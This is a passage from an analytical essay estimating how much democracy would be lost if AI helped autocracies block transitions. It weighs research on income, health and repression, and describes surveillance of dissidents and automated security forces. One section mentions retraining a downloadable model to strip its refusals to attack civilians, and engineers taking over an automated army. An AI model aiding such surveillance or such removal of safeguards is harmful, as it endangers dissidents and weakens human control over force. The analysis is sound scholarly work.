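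A ruling party can also bring about democracy by holding free elections that it correctly expects to win. In South Korea, the military rulers' chosen candidate won a fair presidential election, and most researchers date the country's democracy from 1988, when he took office. Taiwan's old ruling party has also won power in free elections. Miller finds that over the last 20 years or so this path has been about as common as the path through violent shocks, and that it produces smoother transitions and more durable democracies. He also believes that the Chinese Communist Party would almost certainly win a first free election. But it has little reason to hold one, because it could lose a later election and would give up tools of control in the meantime. In Miller's account, a confident party democratizes only if it also sees its hold on power weakening.

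A ruler's death or retirement creates another opening for democracy. Francisco Franco and his allies gave power to King Juan Carlos and Adolfo Suárez, whom they trusted to preserve the Spanish regime, but the two men dismantled it. In another article, Treisman finds that higher national income leads to democracy mainly after a dictator has left office. Reformers tend either to democratize or to lose power quickly, so leaders who stay in power for long are rarely reformers.

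A change of ruler alone seldom leads to lasting democracy. In 1990, Huntington named 16 countries with aging long-term rulers whose departure would remove one obstacle to democracy. All those rulers have since gone. Only two of the countries, Malawi and Lesotho, were democracies at the end of 2025, although some others, such as Indonesia and Zambia, had been democracies for a time.

Defeat in war discredits a government at home or lets the victors decide its future. Argentina's generals lost power after losing the Falklands War, and Japan became a democracy under American occupation. Foreign pressure without war can also lead to democracy, but its results were uneven even in the best-known case, the communist countries of 1988. Of those 16 countries, five soon ceased to exist as states and Afghanistan fell apart under warlords. Geddes and colleagues report that five of the other ten democratized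 and five still had their communist regimes when they wrote.

### Who is leaving autocracy now

Only 18 countries were democratizing in 2025, after 15 years of stagnation. Eight of them are what Nord and colleagues call stand-alone cases, meaning that democratization followed a period of relative stability. These eight countries have 40 million inhabitants in total. (The report gives this as 0.005 percent of the world's population. The correct figure is about 0.5 percent.)

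Even fewer people than this are gaining democracy for the first time. Most of the 40 million live in Sri Lanka and the Dominican Republic, which were already democracies when their improvements began, as was Solomon Islands. The five stand-alone cases that began as autocracies were Fiji, the Gambia, Montenegro, the Seychelles and Timor-Leste, which together have about six million people. The Seychelles went furthest, from an electoral autocracy in 2012 to what is now the only liberal democracy in sub-Saharan Africa.

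The other ten are U-turns, in which a country starts to recover within five years of a decline. Five of these countries, including Brazil and Poland, never stopped being democracies. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia became autocracies and then returned to democracy, though Zambia has since slipped back. Benin and Thailand have improved but are still autocracies.

Nord and colleagues also report a "success rate" of 70 percent for autocracies that start to democratize. Ten of the 18 countries were autocracies when their current improvement began, and seven of those ten are now democracies. With so few cases, one more failure would have lowered the rate to 60 percent.

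The rate also excludes autocracies that never start to democratize. A country joins the list only after its score on the Electoral Democracy Index has risen by a total of more than 0.1, so a protest movement that the police crush in its first week does not count as a failure. Countries leave the list when their improvement ends. Tunisia's score rose slightly when elections returned after the president seized power in 2021, but the country has now left the list without becoming a democracy. Of the 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, only Benin, Thailand and Zambia were on the list, and Zambia was getting worse. The chance that an average autocracy becomes a democracy in the next few years is therefore far below 70 percent.

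Elections were the turning point in most of the recent successful transitions. In the Gambia, Montenegro, the Seychelles, Fiji and Mauritius, the government lost an election and gave up power. All five countries are small, and this kind of transition is possible only where the ruler holds elections that the opposition has some chance of winning. A closed autocracy such as China would first have to introduce such elections.

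### How often new democracies fail

Nord and colleagues use the term Bell-turn for the opposite of a U-turn, democratization followed within five years by a decline. Twenty countries are now in a Bell-turn. Fourteen of them were democracies at some point during the episode, and only four still are, which they call a "fatality rate" of 70 percent.

This 70 percent has a similar problem to the "success rate". It covers only countries already in decline and leaves out Portugal, Spain and every other new democracy that did not decline, so it is much too high as an estimate of how often new democracies fail. It does show that once a young democracy starts to decline, it often becomes an autocracy.

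Some transitions failed after about a year, as in Libya, and others after more than two decades, as in Indonesia. The armed forces ended the transitions in Burkina Faso, Niger and Myanmar, while elected leaders were mostly responsible for the failures in El Salvador and Nicaragua. Miller expects democracies that follow violent shocks to be especially fragile, because the divisions that weakened the old regime, such as those between army factions, remain.

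Declines in democracy can also be reversed. In *When Autocratization is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and other V-Dem researchers identified 102 such "U-turns" since 1900. Slightly more than half of all declines became U-turns, and in the last 30 years the share was 73 percent. In nine out of ten U-turns, the country regained or exceeded its earlier level of democracy.

Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr disputed this optimistic picture in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025). They argued that countries often begin to decline again soon after recovering. The two findings are compatible, because a country can regain its earlier level of democracy and then lose it. Zambia restored democracy in 2022 and lost it again by 2025. Ecuador's recovery ended in 2022, and the country is now on V-Dem's list of those that may be starting to autocratize.

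Relapse into autocracy reduces the value of each transition to democracy but makes more transitions possible. AI could therefore prevent more transitions in a country that has moved back and forth several times than in one that has never moved, but the country would lose less democracy each time.

### Yearly exit rates

How long autocracy usually lasts gives an estimate of the yearly rate at which countries leave it. Geddes and colleagues report that the median unbroken period of autocracy is 28 years by the Polity scores, a common measure, and 23 years by the classification of Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, another common one. If the chance of leaving were the same every year, these medians would mean exit rates of about 2.5 and 3 percent. The true rates would be lower if the medians leave out periods of autocracy that had not yet ended, or count them as ending when the data end.

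From the regime data, we can estimate that at most roughly 3 percent of autocracies became democracies in an average year. Even if all 280 regimes had ended by 2010, fewer than half would have given way to democracy. That makes fewer than 140 transitions in 4,587 country-years (one country observed for one year).

The next table adds rates calculated from Huntington's counts and from changes in V-Dem's classification. Huntington reports only totals for the reversals, so the rates for the two reversals are net of any countries that became democracies in the same years.

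| Direction | Evidence | Approximate yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autocracy to democracy | Median length of autocracy, 23 to 28 years | 2.5 to 3% |
| Autocracy to democracy | At least 30 transitions from 1974 to 1990, among roughly 100 to 130 countries | 1.4 to 1.9% |
| Autocracy to democracy | At least 4 of about 93 countries in 2025 | 4% |
| Democracy to autocracy | Fall from 29 to 12 democracies, 1926 to 1942 | 5%, net |
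| Democracy to autocracy | Fall from 36 to 30 democracies, 1962 to 1975 | 1.4%, net |
| Democracy to autocracy | At least 3 of about 86 countries in 2025 | 3.5% |

Six of the seven changes behind the high rates for 2025, including those in Nigeria and Zambia, are within V-Dem's margin of error. Only Mauritius, which returned to democracy after its government lost the 2024 election, clearly changed type. If only Mauritius is counted, about 1 percent of autocracies became democracies in 2025, and no democracies became autocracies.

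A plausible long-run exit rate from autocracy is 1.5 to 3 percent a year. Democracies have broken down at a similar rate in ordinary times and at a much higher rate in the worst times. Because these rates are so close, a modest change in either can reverse the trend in the number of democracies. Since 2016, that number has fallen by only about 1 percent a year.

Exit rates also differ greatly from the average depending on the type of autocracy. About 13 percent of military regimes collapsed each year, and more than half of those collapses led to democracy, so their exit rate was above 6.5 percent. Only about 2 percent of monarchies fell each year, and of the eight countries where an autocratic monarchy ended, only Nepal became a democracy. That would be an exit rate of about 0.25 percent, or an average wait of 400 years, although a single country is very weak evidence.

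Past experience of democracy matters too. Of the 30 countries that democratized between 1974 and 1990, 23 had been democracies before, whereas almost none of the 90 or so remaining autocracies had significant democratic experience. Many of the easier cases therefore democratized early in the third wave. Military regimes have also become rarer since the 1980s, while personalist dictatorships, which are the least likely to become democracies when they collapse, have become more common. Both changes would probably have lowered the average exit rate even without AI.

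## How much would be lost if transitions stopped

At exit rates of 1.5 to 3 percent a year, between 65 and 88 percent of autocracies would become democracies at least once in the next 70 years. If these transitions stopped, the loss would depend on how much better democracy is for people and how many years of it they would have had. Researchers have measured some of the benefits, mainly in income and health, but disagree about their size. The number of years lost follows from the exit rates, and it would be large even if AI only made transitions rarer.

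### Income

The best-known estimate comes from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019), which followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. The paper concluded that a country that becomes a democracy and remains one is about 20 percent richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been.

Countries tend to democratize after an economic slump, so comparing their incomes before and after mixes up the effect of democracy with the slump and the recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries whose GDP per person had followed a similar path over the previous four years. They also controlled for permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and for anything that affected the whole world in a given year. Two other methods gave similar results. Adjusting for how likely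 each country was to democratize gave a gain of 20 to 25 percent. Using only the part of democratization that regional waves predict, so that a country's own economic prospects could not explain the result, gave about 25 percent.

In the main model, democracy adds about 0.8 percent to GDP per person in the first year, and the economy then closes roughly 3.7 percent of the gap to its long-run level each year. Dividing the first number by the second (0.787/0.037) gives a long-run effect of about 21 percent. Because the divisor is small, a modest error in it changes the result a lot.

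Pesaran and Smith (2026), in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, reanalyzed the same data without the original assumptions that worldwide trends affect every economy equally and that all economies return to their long-run level at the same speed. They estimated that economies close 16 to 35 percent of the gap to that level each year. The estimated long-run effect of democracy fell to 4 to 6 percent and was at best marginally significant. The first-year effect was no smaller than before, so the dispute is mostly about how long the effect keeps growing. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves report a long-run effect of only 6.1 percent when they give each country its own trend.

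Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, allowed the effect to differ from country to country. The study compared 61 countries that had changed type with 38 that had never become democracies, and found an average gain of about 10 percent. The estimate based on regional waves lost statistical significance when Eberhardt dropped 3 to 7 percent of the observations, whereas the new estimate remained significant until about a third were dropped. Transitions that began with a ruler's mistake, in Treisman's sense, appeared to bring higher long-run growth than others. If AI mainly helps rulers avoid mistakes, the transitions it prevents may be among the more valuable ones.

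Other research also suggests that democracy has a positive but moderate effect on growth. *Does democracy cause growth?* (Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, 2020) pooled 2,047 estimates from 188 studies and found a benefit that publication bias could not explain. The effect was about a third as strong as that of human capital (education and skills), and it varied between regions and decades. Democracy Without Borders reports an Atlantic Council estimate of an 8.8 percent gain after 20 years, with gains visible only after six to eight years.

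The best guess is probably that a transition to democracy raises income per person by 5 to 10 percent in the long run, and an optimistic guess is 20 percent. An autocracy whose income per person grows by 2 percent a year would reach the same 5 to 10 percent gain in two and a half to five years. If higher incomes were democracy's only benefit, missing transitions would be a fairly small loss.

### Health, famine and state violence

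*The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019) examines 15 countries that clearly became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and were still democracies in 2015. It compares each with a synthetic control, an average of countries that stayed autocratic, weighted to resemble it in income, education, urbanization and child mortality. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15, excluding the effect of HIV, was 3 percent higher in the new democracies than in their synthetic controls. For a 15-year-old who could expect to live another 55 years, that is a gain of just over a year and a half.

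The choice of countries probably makes the effect look larger than it is. New democracies that go badly are more likely to relapse, and countries that relapsed could not be among the 15. The gain also began within a year, at 0.3 percent, sooner than new hospitals or tobacco taxes could have had an effect, so some of it may come from improvements already under way.

The pattern across diseases is more persuasive. A country's accumulated experience of democracy explained 22 percent of the variation over time in its death rate from cardiovascular disease, while GDP explained 12 percent. Democratic experience explained less than half a percent of the variation for diabetes and for mental disorders, and about 3 percent for HIV. Bollyky and colleagues argue that democracy matters most for illnesses that require a working health system and that foreign donors mostly neglect. Autocracies can do very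 well where donors pay. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each added ten years or more to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016.

Free and fair elections seem to be the part of democracy that matters for health. When Bollyky and colleagues left them out of their measure of democracy, its association with deaths from cardiovascular disease, road injuries and tuberculosis was no longer statistically significant. Leaving out any other component did not have this effect. But the association with cardiovascular deaths only narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold when elections were left out, so this evidence is suggestive.

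Researchers disagree more about child deaths. The political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2006 that most earlier comparisons had left out autocracies with good economic and social records, which made democracies look better than they were. After correcting for this and for worldwide health trends, Ross found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. According to *Democracy Matters for Child Health* (2025), most studies find that democracy improves health, and only a few find little or no effect.

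An average effect near zero can hide large effects in both directions. *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* (2022) uses separate estimates for 55 countries to examine why the results differ. Its explanation is that the type of transition affects the institutions and norms that follow. The evidence favors transitions led by peaceful protest over those led by violence.

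Studies of typical transitions also miss the rarest and worst outcomes, such as famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has occurred in a functioning democracy, because a free press reports hunger early and a government that faces elections cannot ignore it. In China, tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961 while officials reported record harvests. Critics cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments, though in far smaller numbers. Sen also recognized that a country can prevent famine without preventing hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's death rate in ordinary years was so much higher than China's that it meant more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused.

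Mass killing by governments shows a similar contrast. *Death by Government* (1994), by the political scientist R. J. Rummel, estimated that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, nearly all of them under autocracies. Critics think many of the national figures are too high. The Soviet Union, Communist China and Nazi Germany account for more than two thirds of the total, and most autocracies never killed on a comparable scale. A transition therefore usually removes a small risk of catastrophe, and an average over a few dozen transitions cannot measure that benefit.

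Everyday repression is far more common, and Nord and colleagues find that torture was getting substantially worse in 33 countries in 2025. However, in *Democracy and the Violation of Human Rights* (2004), Davenport and Armstrong found that repression decreases only once a country has passed a certain level of democracy, so a country that barely crosses V-Dem's line, as Zambia did in 2005, may gain little protection.

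### Having a say and correcting mistakes

Many philosophers think that having a say in one's government matters whatever the results. They argue that people have to live under the same laws, and a ruler who makes those laws alone treats everyone else as an inferior, even if the laws are good. The philosopher Richard Arneson disagrees and thinks a form of government is only as good as its consequences. If he is right, people who miss a transition to a badly run democracy may lose nothing.

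This disagreement affects how to measure the loss. If self-government is valuable in itself, every year of it is worth something to everyone who has it, so a sensible unit is person-years of democracy (one person living in a democracy for one year). If it is valuable only for its results, the years just after a transition are worth less than later ones, because gains in income and health take time to build up.

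Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), defended democracy on the ground that it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. No way of choosing rulers reliably selects good ones, so it matters greatly how long a bad one can stay. Mao Zedong remained the leader of China for 15 years after the famine. Autocracies can correct their mistakes too, as China did with its economic reforms after Mao's death, but they often have to wait for the ruler to die, and the next one may be worse. Popper's argument becomes stronger if AI protects autocrats against coups and uprisings, because these have been the crude means of correction in autocracies.

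### How many years of democracy

A model with two rates can estimate how many years of democracy people would lose. In this model, p is the yearly chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy, and q is the yearly chance that a democracy becomes an autocracy. Each year, the democratic share of countries grows by p times the autocratic share and shrinks by q times the democratic share. The democratic share stays constant when it equals p/(p+q).

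A group of countries that are all autocracies at the start approaches this level gradually, with the remaining gap shrinking at a rate of p+q a year. Over T years, the expected share of time that these countries spend as democracies is

[p/(p+q)] × [1 − (1 − e^(−(p+q)T)) / ((p+q)T)]

where e is about 2.718. The first factor is the long-run democratic share, and the second corrects for the time it takes to get there.

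For illustration, if p is 1.5 percent, q is 1 percent and T is 100 years, the long-run share is 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent, and the correction is about 0.63. Their product is about 0.38, so a country that starts as an autocracy would be democratic for an average of about 38 years over the century. If the population of today's autocracies stayed at its current 6 billion, that would amount to about 228 billion person-years of democracy.

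The next table repeats the calculation with two other pairs of rates. The counts by Acemoglu and colleagues imply an exit rate of 3.6 percent from autocracy (122 transitions in 3,376 country-years) and 2 percent from democracy (71 in 3,558). Both rates are slightly too high because the country-year totals leave out those without GDP data. The stagnation column uses rates of 1 percent from autocracy and 2 percent from democracy, which roughly reproduce the slow fall in the number of democracies since 2016.

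| Effect of AI on exits from autocracy | Illustrative rates (p = 1.5%, q = 1%) | 1960–2010 rates (p = 3.6%, q = 2%) | Stagnation (p = 1%, q = 2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38 years | 53 years | 23 years |
| Exit rate halved | 23 years | 35 years | 13 years |
| No exits for 30 years, then normal | 22 years | 34 years | 14 years |
| Exit rate cut by nine tenths | 5 years | 9 years | 3 years |
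| No exits for a century | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |

AI could cause most of the loss without making autocracies permanent. Cutting each autocracy's yearly chance of a transition by nine tenths removes between 82 and 88 percent of the expected years of democracy in all three columns. With the illustrative rates, a complete freeze on transitions for 30 years removes 16 years of democracy, or about two fifths of the total.

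Halving the exit rate would lose about as many years of democracy over a century as the 30-year freeze, but more over longer periods. With the illustrative rates, the loss from the freeze never exceeds 18 years (60 percent of 30), whereas the loss from a lower exit rate keeps growing for as long as the rate stays low.

The stagnation column weakens the argument about AI. If transitions have already become rare for other reasons, AI could prevent fewer years of democracy over the next century. At the rates in that column, the largest possible loss is about 137 billion person-years instead of 228 billion.

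Relapse also shortens the gain, probably by more than the illustrative rates imply. A q of 1 percent means that a democracy lasts 100 years on average. Eberhardt finds that the median period of democracy in the countries that changed type was 12 years, although some periods were still going on when the data ended in 2010. The 61 countries had 42 reversals, and the median country spent 19 years as a democracy, which suggests that democracy broke down in very roughly 3.5 percent of those years. If q is 3.5 percent, the expected 38 years fall to 24.

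Short periods of democracy may also bring less benefit per year than long ones. Gerring, Knutsen and Maguire argue in *Democracy and human development* that democracy's effect on human development depends on a country's entire regime history. Democracy Journal's *The Democracy Prosperity Link* describes a 2025 paper from the Berlin Social Science Center in which a move toward autocracy does little economic harm in its first few years but leads to much lower incomes after two decades. A country that switches between democracy and autocracy every ten years might therefore be freer in its democratic decades but never see much of the economic benefit.

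### Why averages fit the largest countries badly

The model gives every autocracy the same exit rate, which makes the loss look too large. Suppose that half of the 6 billion people live in countries with an exit rate of 3 percent and the other half in countries that never change. The average is still 1.5 percent, but the expected time in democracy falls from 38 to 28 years. This is because doubling the exit rate for the first half adds only 19 years to their expected time, raising it from 38 to 57, while the other half loses all 38. Actual exit rates probably differ even more, since military regimes give way to democracy far more often than monarchies do.

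An average exit rate is also a poor fit for the largest autocracies. China, with about 1.4 billion people, contributes 53 billion of the 228 billion person-years if its exit rate is 1.5 percent, and nothing if its exit rate is zero. India was a democracy for most of its independent history and might return to democracy much sooner than the average autocracy. If India's exit rate were 5 percent, Indians could expect 69 years of democracy over the century.

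Even if the average rate were right for China, China could become a democracy in 2040 and remain one, or still be an autocracy in 2126. The estimate of 228 billion person-years is good for comparing scenarios, but the actual number therefore depends mostly on what happens in a few countries.

### A frozen map and a one-way closure

The size of the loss also depends on whether today's democracies could still become autocracies. If transitions stopped in both directions, these democracies would be protected from breaking down, and their people would gain some of what people in autocracies lose. They would remain at risk if only transitions to democracy stopped.

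The table starts with the 26 percent of people who live in democracies today and uses the illustrative rates. The last three columns show gains and losses over the century, in billions of person-years of democracy, compared with a world where exit rates don't change.

| Scenario | Share of people in democracies after a century | People now in autocracies | People now in democracies | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
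| Exit rates don't change | 57% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen map | 26% | −228 | +56 | −172 |
| One-way closure | 10% | −228 | −25 | −253 |

The difference is much larger with the stagnation rates. Many of today's democracies would break down at those rates, and a frozen map would prevent that. People in autocracies would lose 137 billion person-years, but people in democracies would keep about 100 billion that they would otherwise lose, so the net loss would be only about 36 billion. The loss from a one-way closure would be about 161 billion. Someone who expects democracy to keep declining should therefore worry much less about a frozen map than about a one-way closure.

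If no country changed regime, the gains would go to people who already live in democracies, and the losses would all fall on people in autocracies. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off would object to adding the two together, as the net figure does.

### Are missing transitions the largest cost?

A transition to democracy is valuable largely because it ends censorship, arrests and torture. Counting lost transitions as a separate harm of AI in autocracies, alongside these abuses, therefore counts some of the harm twice. A fair comparison requires estimating, for each year, which kind of regime people would have lived under without AI.

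Let v be the yearly harm of living in an ordinary autocracy instead of a democracy, and let h be the extra yearly harm if AI makes the autocracy more repressive. Suppose AI stops all exits from autocracy for a century. At the illustrative rates, people would otherwise have spent 62 of those years under autocracy and 38 in a democracy. AI therefore adds a harm of h in each of the 62 years and v + h in each of the 38, for a total of 100h + 38v. The missing transitions account for the 38v, which is the larger part if h is less than 38 percent of v.

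One could also attribute the extra repression in those 38 years to the missing transitions, since a transition would have spared people from it. The missing transitions would then account for a loss of 38(v + h), against 62h for the harsher autocracy, and would be the larger part unless h is more than about 1.6 times v. Both ways of dividing the loss are defensible, because the extra repression in those years requires both a harsher autocracy and the absence of a transition.

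Whether missing transitions are the largest harm therefore depends on how much AI changes life under autocracy. It may change little for a Vietnamese shopkeeper who stays out of politics. For the Uyghurs of Xinjiang, whom Chinese authorities have put under mass surveillance and detained in huge numbers, the extra harm could easily exceed 38 percent of the ordinary difference between autocracy and democracy. AI could even make some autocracies less brutal, because a ruler who can identify opponents precisely has less need to terrorize everyone else. In those countries, nearly all the harm would come from missing transitions.

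The condition is harder to meet if AI has a weaker effect on exits. If AI only halves the exit rate, people lose 15 years of democracy but spend 77 years under the harsher autocracy, so h has to be below 20 percent of v. With the stagnation rates, h has to be below 23 percent of v even if AI stops exits completely.

AI might also help elected leaders turn democracies into autocracies. If q doubled from its illustrative rate, the world would lose about 77 billion person-years of democracy over a century, compared with about 103 billion if p halved. Either change would lower the long-run democratic share from 60 to 43 percent. Halving p causes the larger loss because most people start out in autocracies, but if AI somewhat more than doubled q, the loss from that change would be larger.

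Discounting the future makes missing transitions count for less, because most of the lost democracy lies decades ahead, while harsher repression can start at once. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the expected 38 years of democracy are worth about 8 years today, and h has to be below 26 percent of v instead of 38 percent. Discounting also makes delays matter relatively more. A 30-year freeze causes two thirds of the loss from a century without exits, compared with two fifths without discounting.

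Economists discount future income partly because people will probably be richer later and need extra money less. That reason doesn't apply to torture or imprisonment, and many philosophers hold that a harm matters equally whenever it occurs. Uncertainty is a better reason to discount, because a major war or a new technology could change politics so much before 2100 that exit rates from the last century would no longer help predict future ones.

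## How AI could close the routes out of autocracy

Every route out of autocracy depends on people whom the ruler does not fully control, such as protesters, soldiers, workers, officials who report bad news, and foreign governments. AI could reduce their influence, in some ways with existing technology. The AI models of December 2026 can already search a country's messages for signs of a planned protest. Replacing an army, or making most people's work unnecessary, would take much more advanced AI and robots than any government has yet.

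| Route | How AI could close it | What this requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protest | Police find organizers before a crowd forms | Present systems |
| Defection | Machines carry out orders that soldiers and police might refuse | Automated security forces, though present systems can already watch officers for disloyalty |
| Bargaining | Rulers stop needing citizens' work or fearing their revolt | Automated security forces and a largely automated economy |
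| Misjudgment | Better information prevents rulers' mistakes | Present systems |
| Outside pressure | Autocracies get AI without help from democracies | Present systems for surveillance, and many advanced chips for military and economic strength |

### Finding protesters early

Most protests start small. A few people have to find others who are angry, agree on a time and place, and convince them that enough people will come to make it safe. Police who find the organizers at this stage can stop the protest with a few visits or arrests, without facing a crowd.

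Finding dissidents through surveillance used to take a great deal of labor, because phone taps and informers produced more material than officers could review. A language model can read every message on a platform, transcribe calls and give officers a short list of names. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) names four features that make AI systems useful for this work: they take in huge amounts of data, reach conclusions that nobody can inspect, make decisions automatically and need no human in the loop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it puts real pressure on the government.

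If each member of a large secret network becomes slightly more likely to expose it, the network can become much more likely to be discovered. Suppose each member independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it each month. A network of 100 people then has about a 10 percent chance of being discovered each month. If better surveillance raises each member's risk to 1 percent, the network's risk rises to about 63 percent. The organizers could keep the network small, but then it could not bring out a large crowd.

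Citizens have AI too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that every dissident might carry an AI version of Srđa Popović, a leader of the movement that helped bring down the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević. Downloadable models make this easier because a dissident can run one on a private computer, where no company or government sees the questions.

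Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two scholars of Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that they think AI does not inherently favor governments or protesters. Both recalled that people had expected social media to spread democracy, but governments and protesters both learned to use it. However, Roberts also pointed out that most people now get their answers from a few large models. China can block ChatGPT and control the Chinese models that people use instead, which makes censorship easier than it was when information was spread across many sites.

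AI probably helps the police more than the protesters at this stage. It can give dissidents good advice about tactics and security, but they mainly lack the knowledge that thousands of others will join them. They have to communicate widely to get that knowledge, usually over networks that the ruler controls.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, object that a search for dissidents produces too many false alarms to be useful. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten, but it also flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. A stricter setting would flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the ten. They call this tradeoff the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that no improvement in AI can remove it. They accept that AI works well for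 tracking people the police already suspect.

The arithmetic is right for a single scan. But a second, equally accurate check of the 10,000 people flagged would leave only about 100 innocent people on the list, if its errors were independent of the first scan's. Alarms used to pile up because human analysts had to do this checking, but AI agents can now do much of it cheaply. A ruler can also tolerate many false alarms if the response is a warning phone call and not an arrest. The objection is stronger where dissidents have learned to look ordinary, because both checks would miss the same people.

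Surveillance also deters people whom nobody is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching them. But once people see the system make obvious mistakes, they may become less afraid and more angry.

Early detection helps a ruler least against protests that have no organizers. A sudden rise in fuel prices or a police killing can bring thousands of people onto the streets within hours, all reacting to the same news. A list of their names is of little immediate use to the ruler, who needs people willing to use force.

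### Replacing soldiers and police

An order to fire on a crowd passes from the ruler through generals and officers to soldiers, and it fails if enough of them refuse. They may refuse because they have relatives in the crowd, expect the ruler to fall, or find the order monstrous. Amodei argues in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), that the need for people to carry out orders limits how repressive autocracies can be, and that an autocracy with powerful AI would not have this limit.

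Automation could weaken this check gradually. AI can already read officers' messages and track whom they meet, so military plots run the same risk of discovery as protest networks. Later, drones and software might let 5,000 people do the work of 100,000. The ruler could then pay each of them 20 times as much from the same budget, and recruit only from the ruling family, party or ethnic group. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that security forces can restrain a government by overthrowing it or by standing aside while others do. A fully automated force that obeyed the ruler would do neither, because it would have no soldiers who could refuse orders.

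No autocrat has such a force today. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people who act on what AI detects can still shirk, defect or disobey. For example, a camera can identify every person in a square, but police officers still have to clear the square.

Even a ruler with an automated army could not be sure of its loyalty. Developers cannot yet reliably tell whether an AI system will behave in a real crisis as it did in tests, and an autocrat would struggle to test it in a real uprising beforehand. A reader of Forethought's coup paper commented that anyone who uses AI to take power has to trust it with that power and cannot easily use people to control it. The system might also refuse to attack civilians because its developer trained it to refuse. A ruler could retrain a downloadable model to remove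 such refusals, but the retraining could introduce new faults.

An automated army would still depend on the people who update its software, hold its passwords and supply its parts. If 50 engineers could switch off the army, they would have the power that generals used to have. A ruler could divide that power among rival teams that check each other, much as many autocrats now keep several security services.

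These weaknesses could bring down an autocrat without opening a route to democracy. Soldiers who refuse to shoot often do so because they have ties to people in the crowd. An engineer could take over an automated army without any such tie, and would then depend on the population as little as the old autocrat did. In Miller's account, a coup could lead to democracy because the insecure new leader gave in to public pressure. A new leader with an automated army would have much less reason to give in.

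### Why rulers might concede democracy

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known model of why a ruling elite would give other people the vote. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) explains the nineteenth-century reforms as a way to prevent revolution. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

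In the model, a rich elite holds power, and a larger group of poor citizens can only occasionally organize a revolt. When a revolt is possible, the elite can offer citizens money, promise them more later, or give them the vote. Acemoglu's lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026) add the option of repression.

Suppose citizens always win if they revolt, but a revolt permanently destroys part of the economy. Let s be the elite's share of national income and d the share a revolt would destroy. Citizens receive 1 − s without a revolt and 1 − d after one, so they prefer to revolt if s is greater than d. Otherwise, the elite can stay in power without conceding anything.

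Suppose national income is 100, of which the elite receive 60 and citizens 40. A revolt would destroy 52 and leave citizens with the remaining 48, so they would rather revolt than accept 40. Democracy would let them vote for taxes that move 10 from the elite to them, which would give them 50, so they would no longer gain by revolting.

The elite would rather promise the same 10 and stay in power. But citizens know that the elite will pay only when a revolt is possible. If these openings come in one period out of four, and people give each period 80 percent of the weight of the one before, the periods with an opening (including the current one) carry 40 percent of the total weight. The promise is worth only 4 to citizens, which raises their total to 44. This is less than the 48 they would get from a revolt, so the elite have to choose between democracy and repression.

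The elite loses 10 in every period under democracy, but it loses from repression only during openings. It therefore does better with repression if it loses less than 10/0.4, or 25, each time. The next table assumes that it loses 30 each time, except in the last row.

| Case | Citizens' income with a promise | After a revolt | In a democracy | Elite prefer repression if it costs less than | Result |
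| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 44 | 48 | 50 | 25 | Democracy |
| Revolt destroys 65 instead of 52 | 44 | 35 | 50 | Not needed | No concessions |
| Openings in one period out of 16 | 42.5 | 48 | 50 | 40 | Repression |
| Repression costs 10 instead of 30 | 44 | 48 | 50 | 25 | Repression |

The second row shows what happens when revolt loses its force. Citizens lose the vote they would have gained, and they also lose the money that the elite would have paid to calm them. (In the model AI would make a revolt more destructive. In practice it might make revolts fail more often, which would reduce their expected value in a similar way.)

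Openings become rarer in the third row, as they might under better surveillance. In the original model, which had no repression, rare openings made democracy more likely because citizens could not trust a promise that the elite would seldom have to keep. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. But when openings are rare, the elite also seldom have to pay for repression. AI that only made revolts less frequent would therefore help democracy only if repression remained very expensive.

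The last row covers both workers' loss of leverage and cheaper policing. Repression is expensive partly because it interrupts work. Strikes close factories, and workers in prison produce nothing. If machines did most of the work, the elite would lose little by ignoring or imprisoning strikers.

Automation could also move income from workers to the owners of AI. Citizens would then have more to gain from a revolt, but they would also vote for more redistribution in a democracy, so the elite would spend more on repression to prevent one. Acemoglu concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality.

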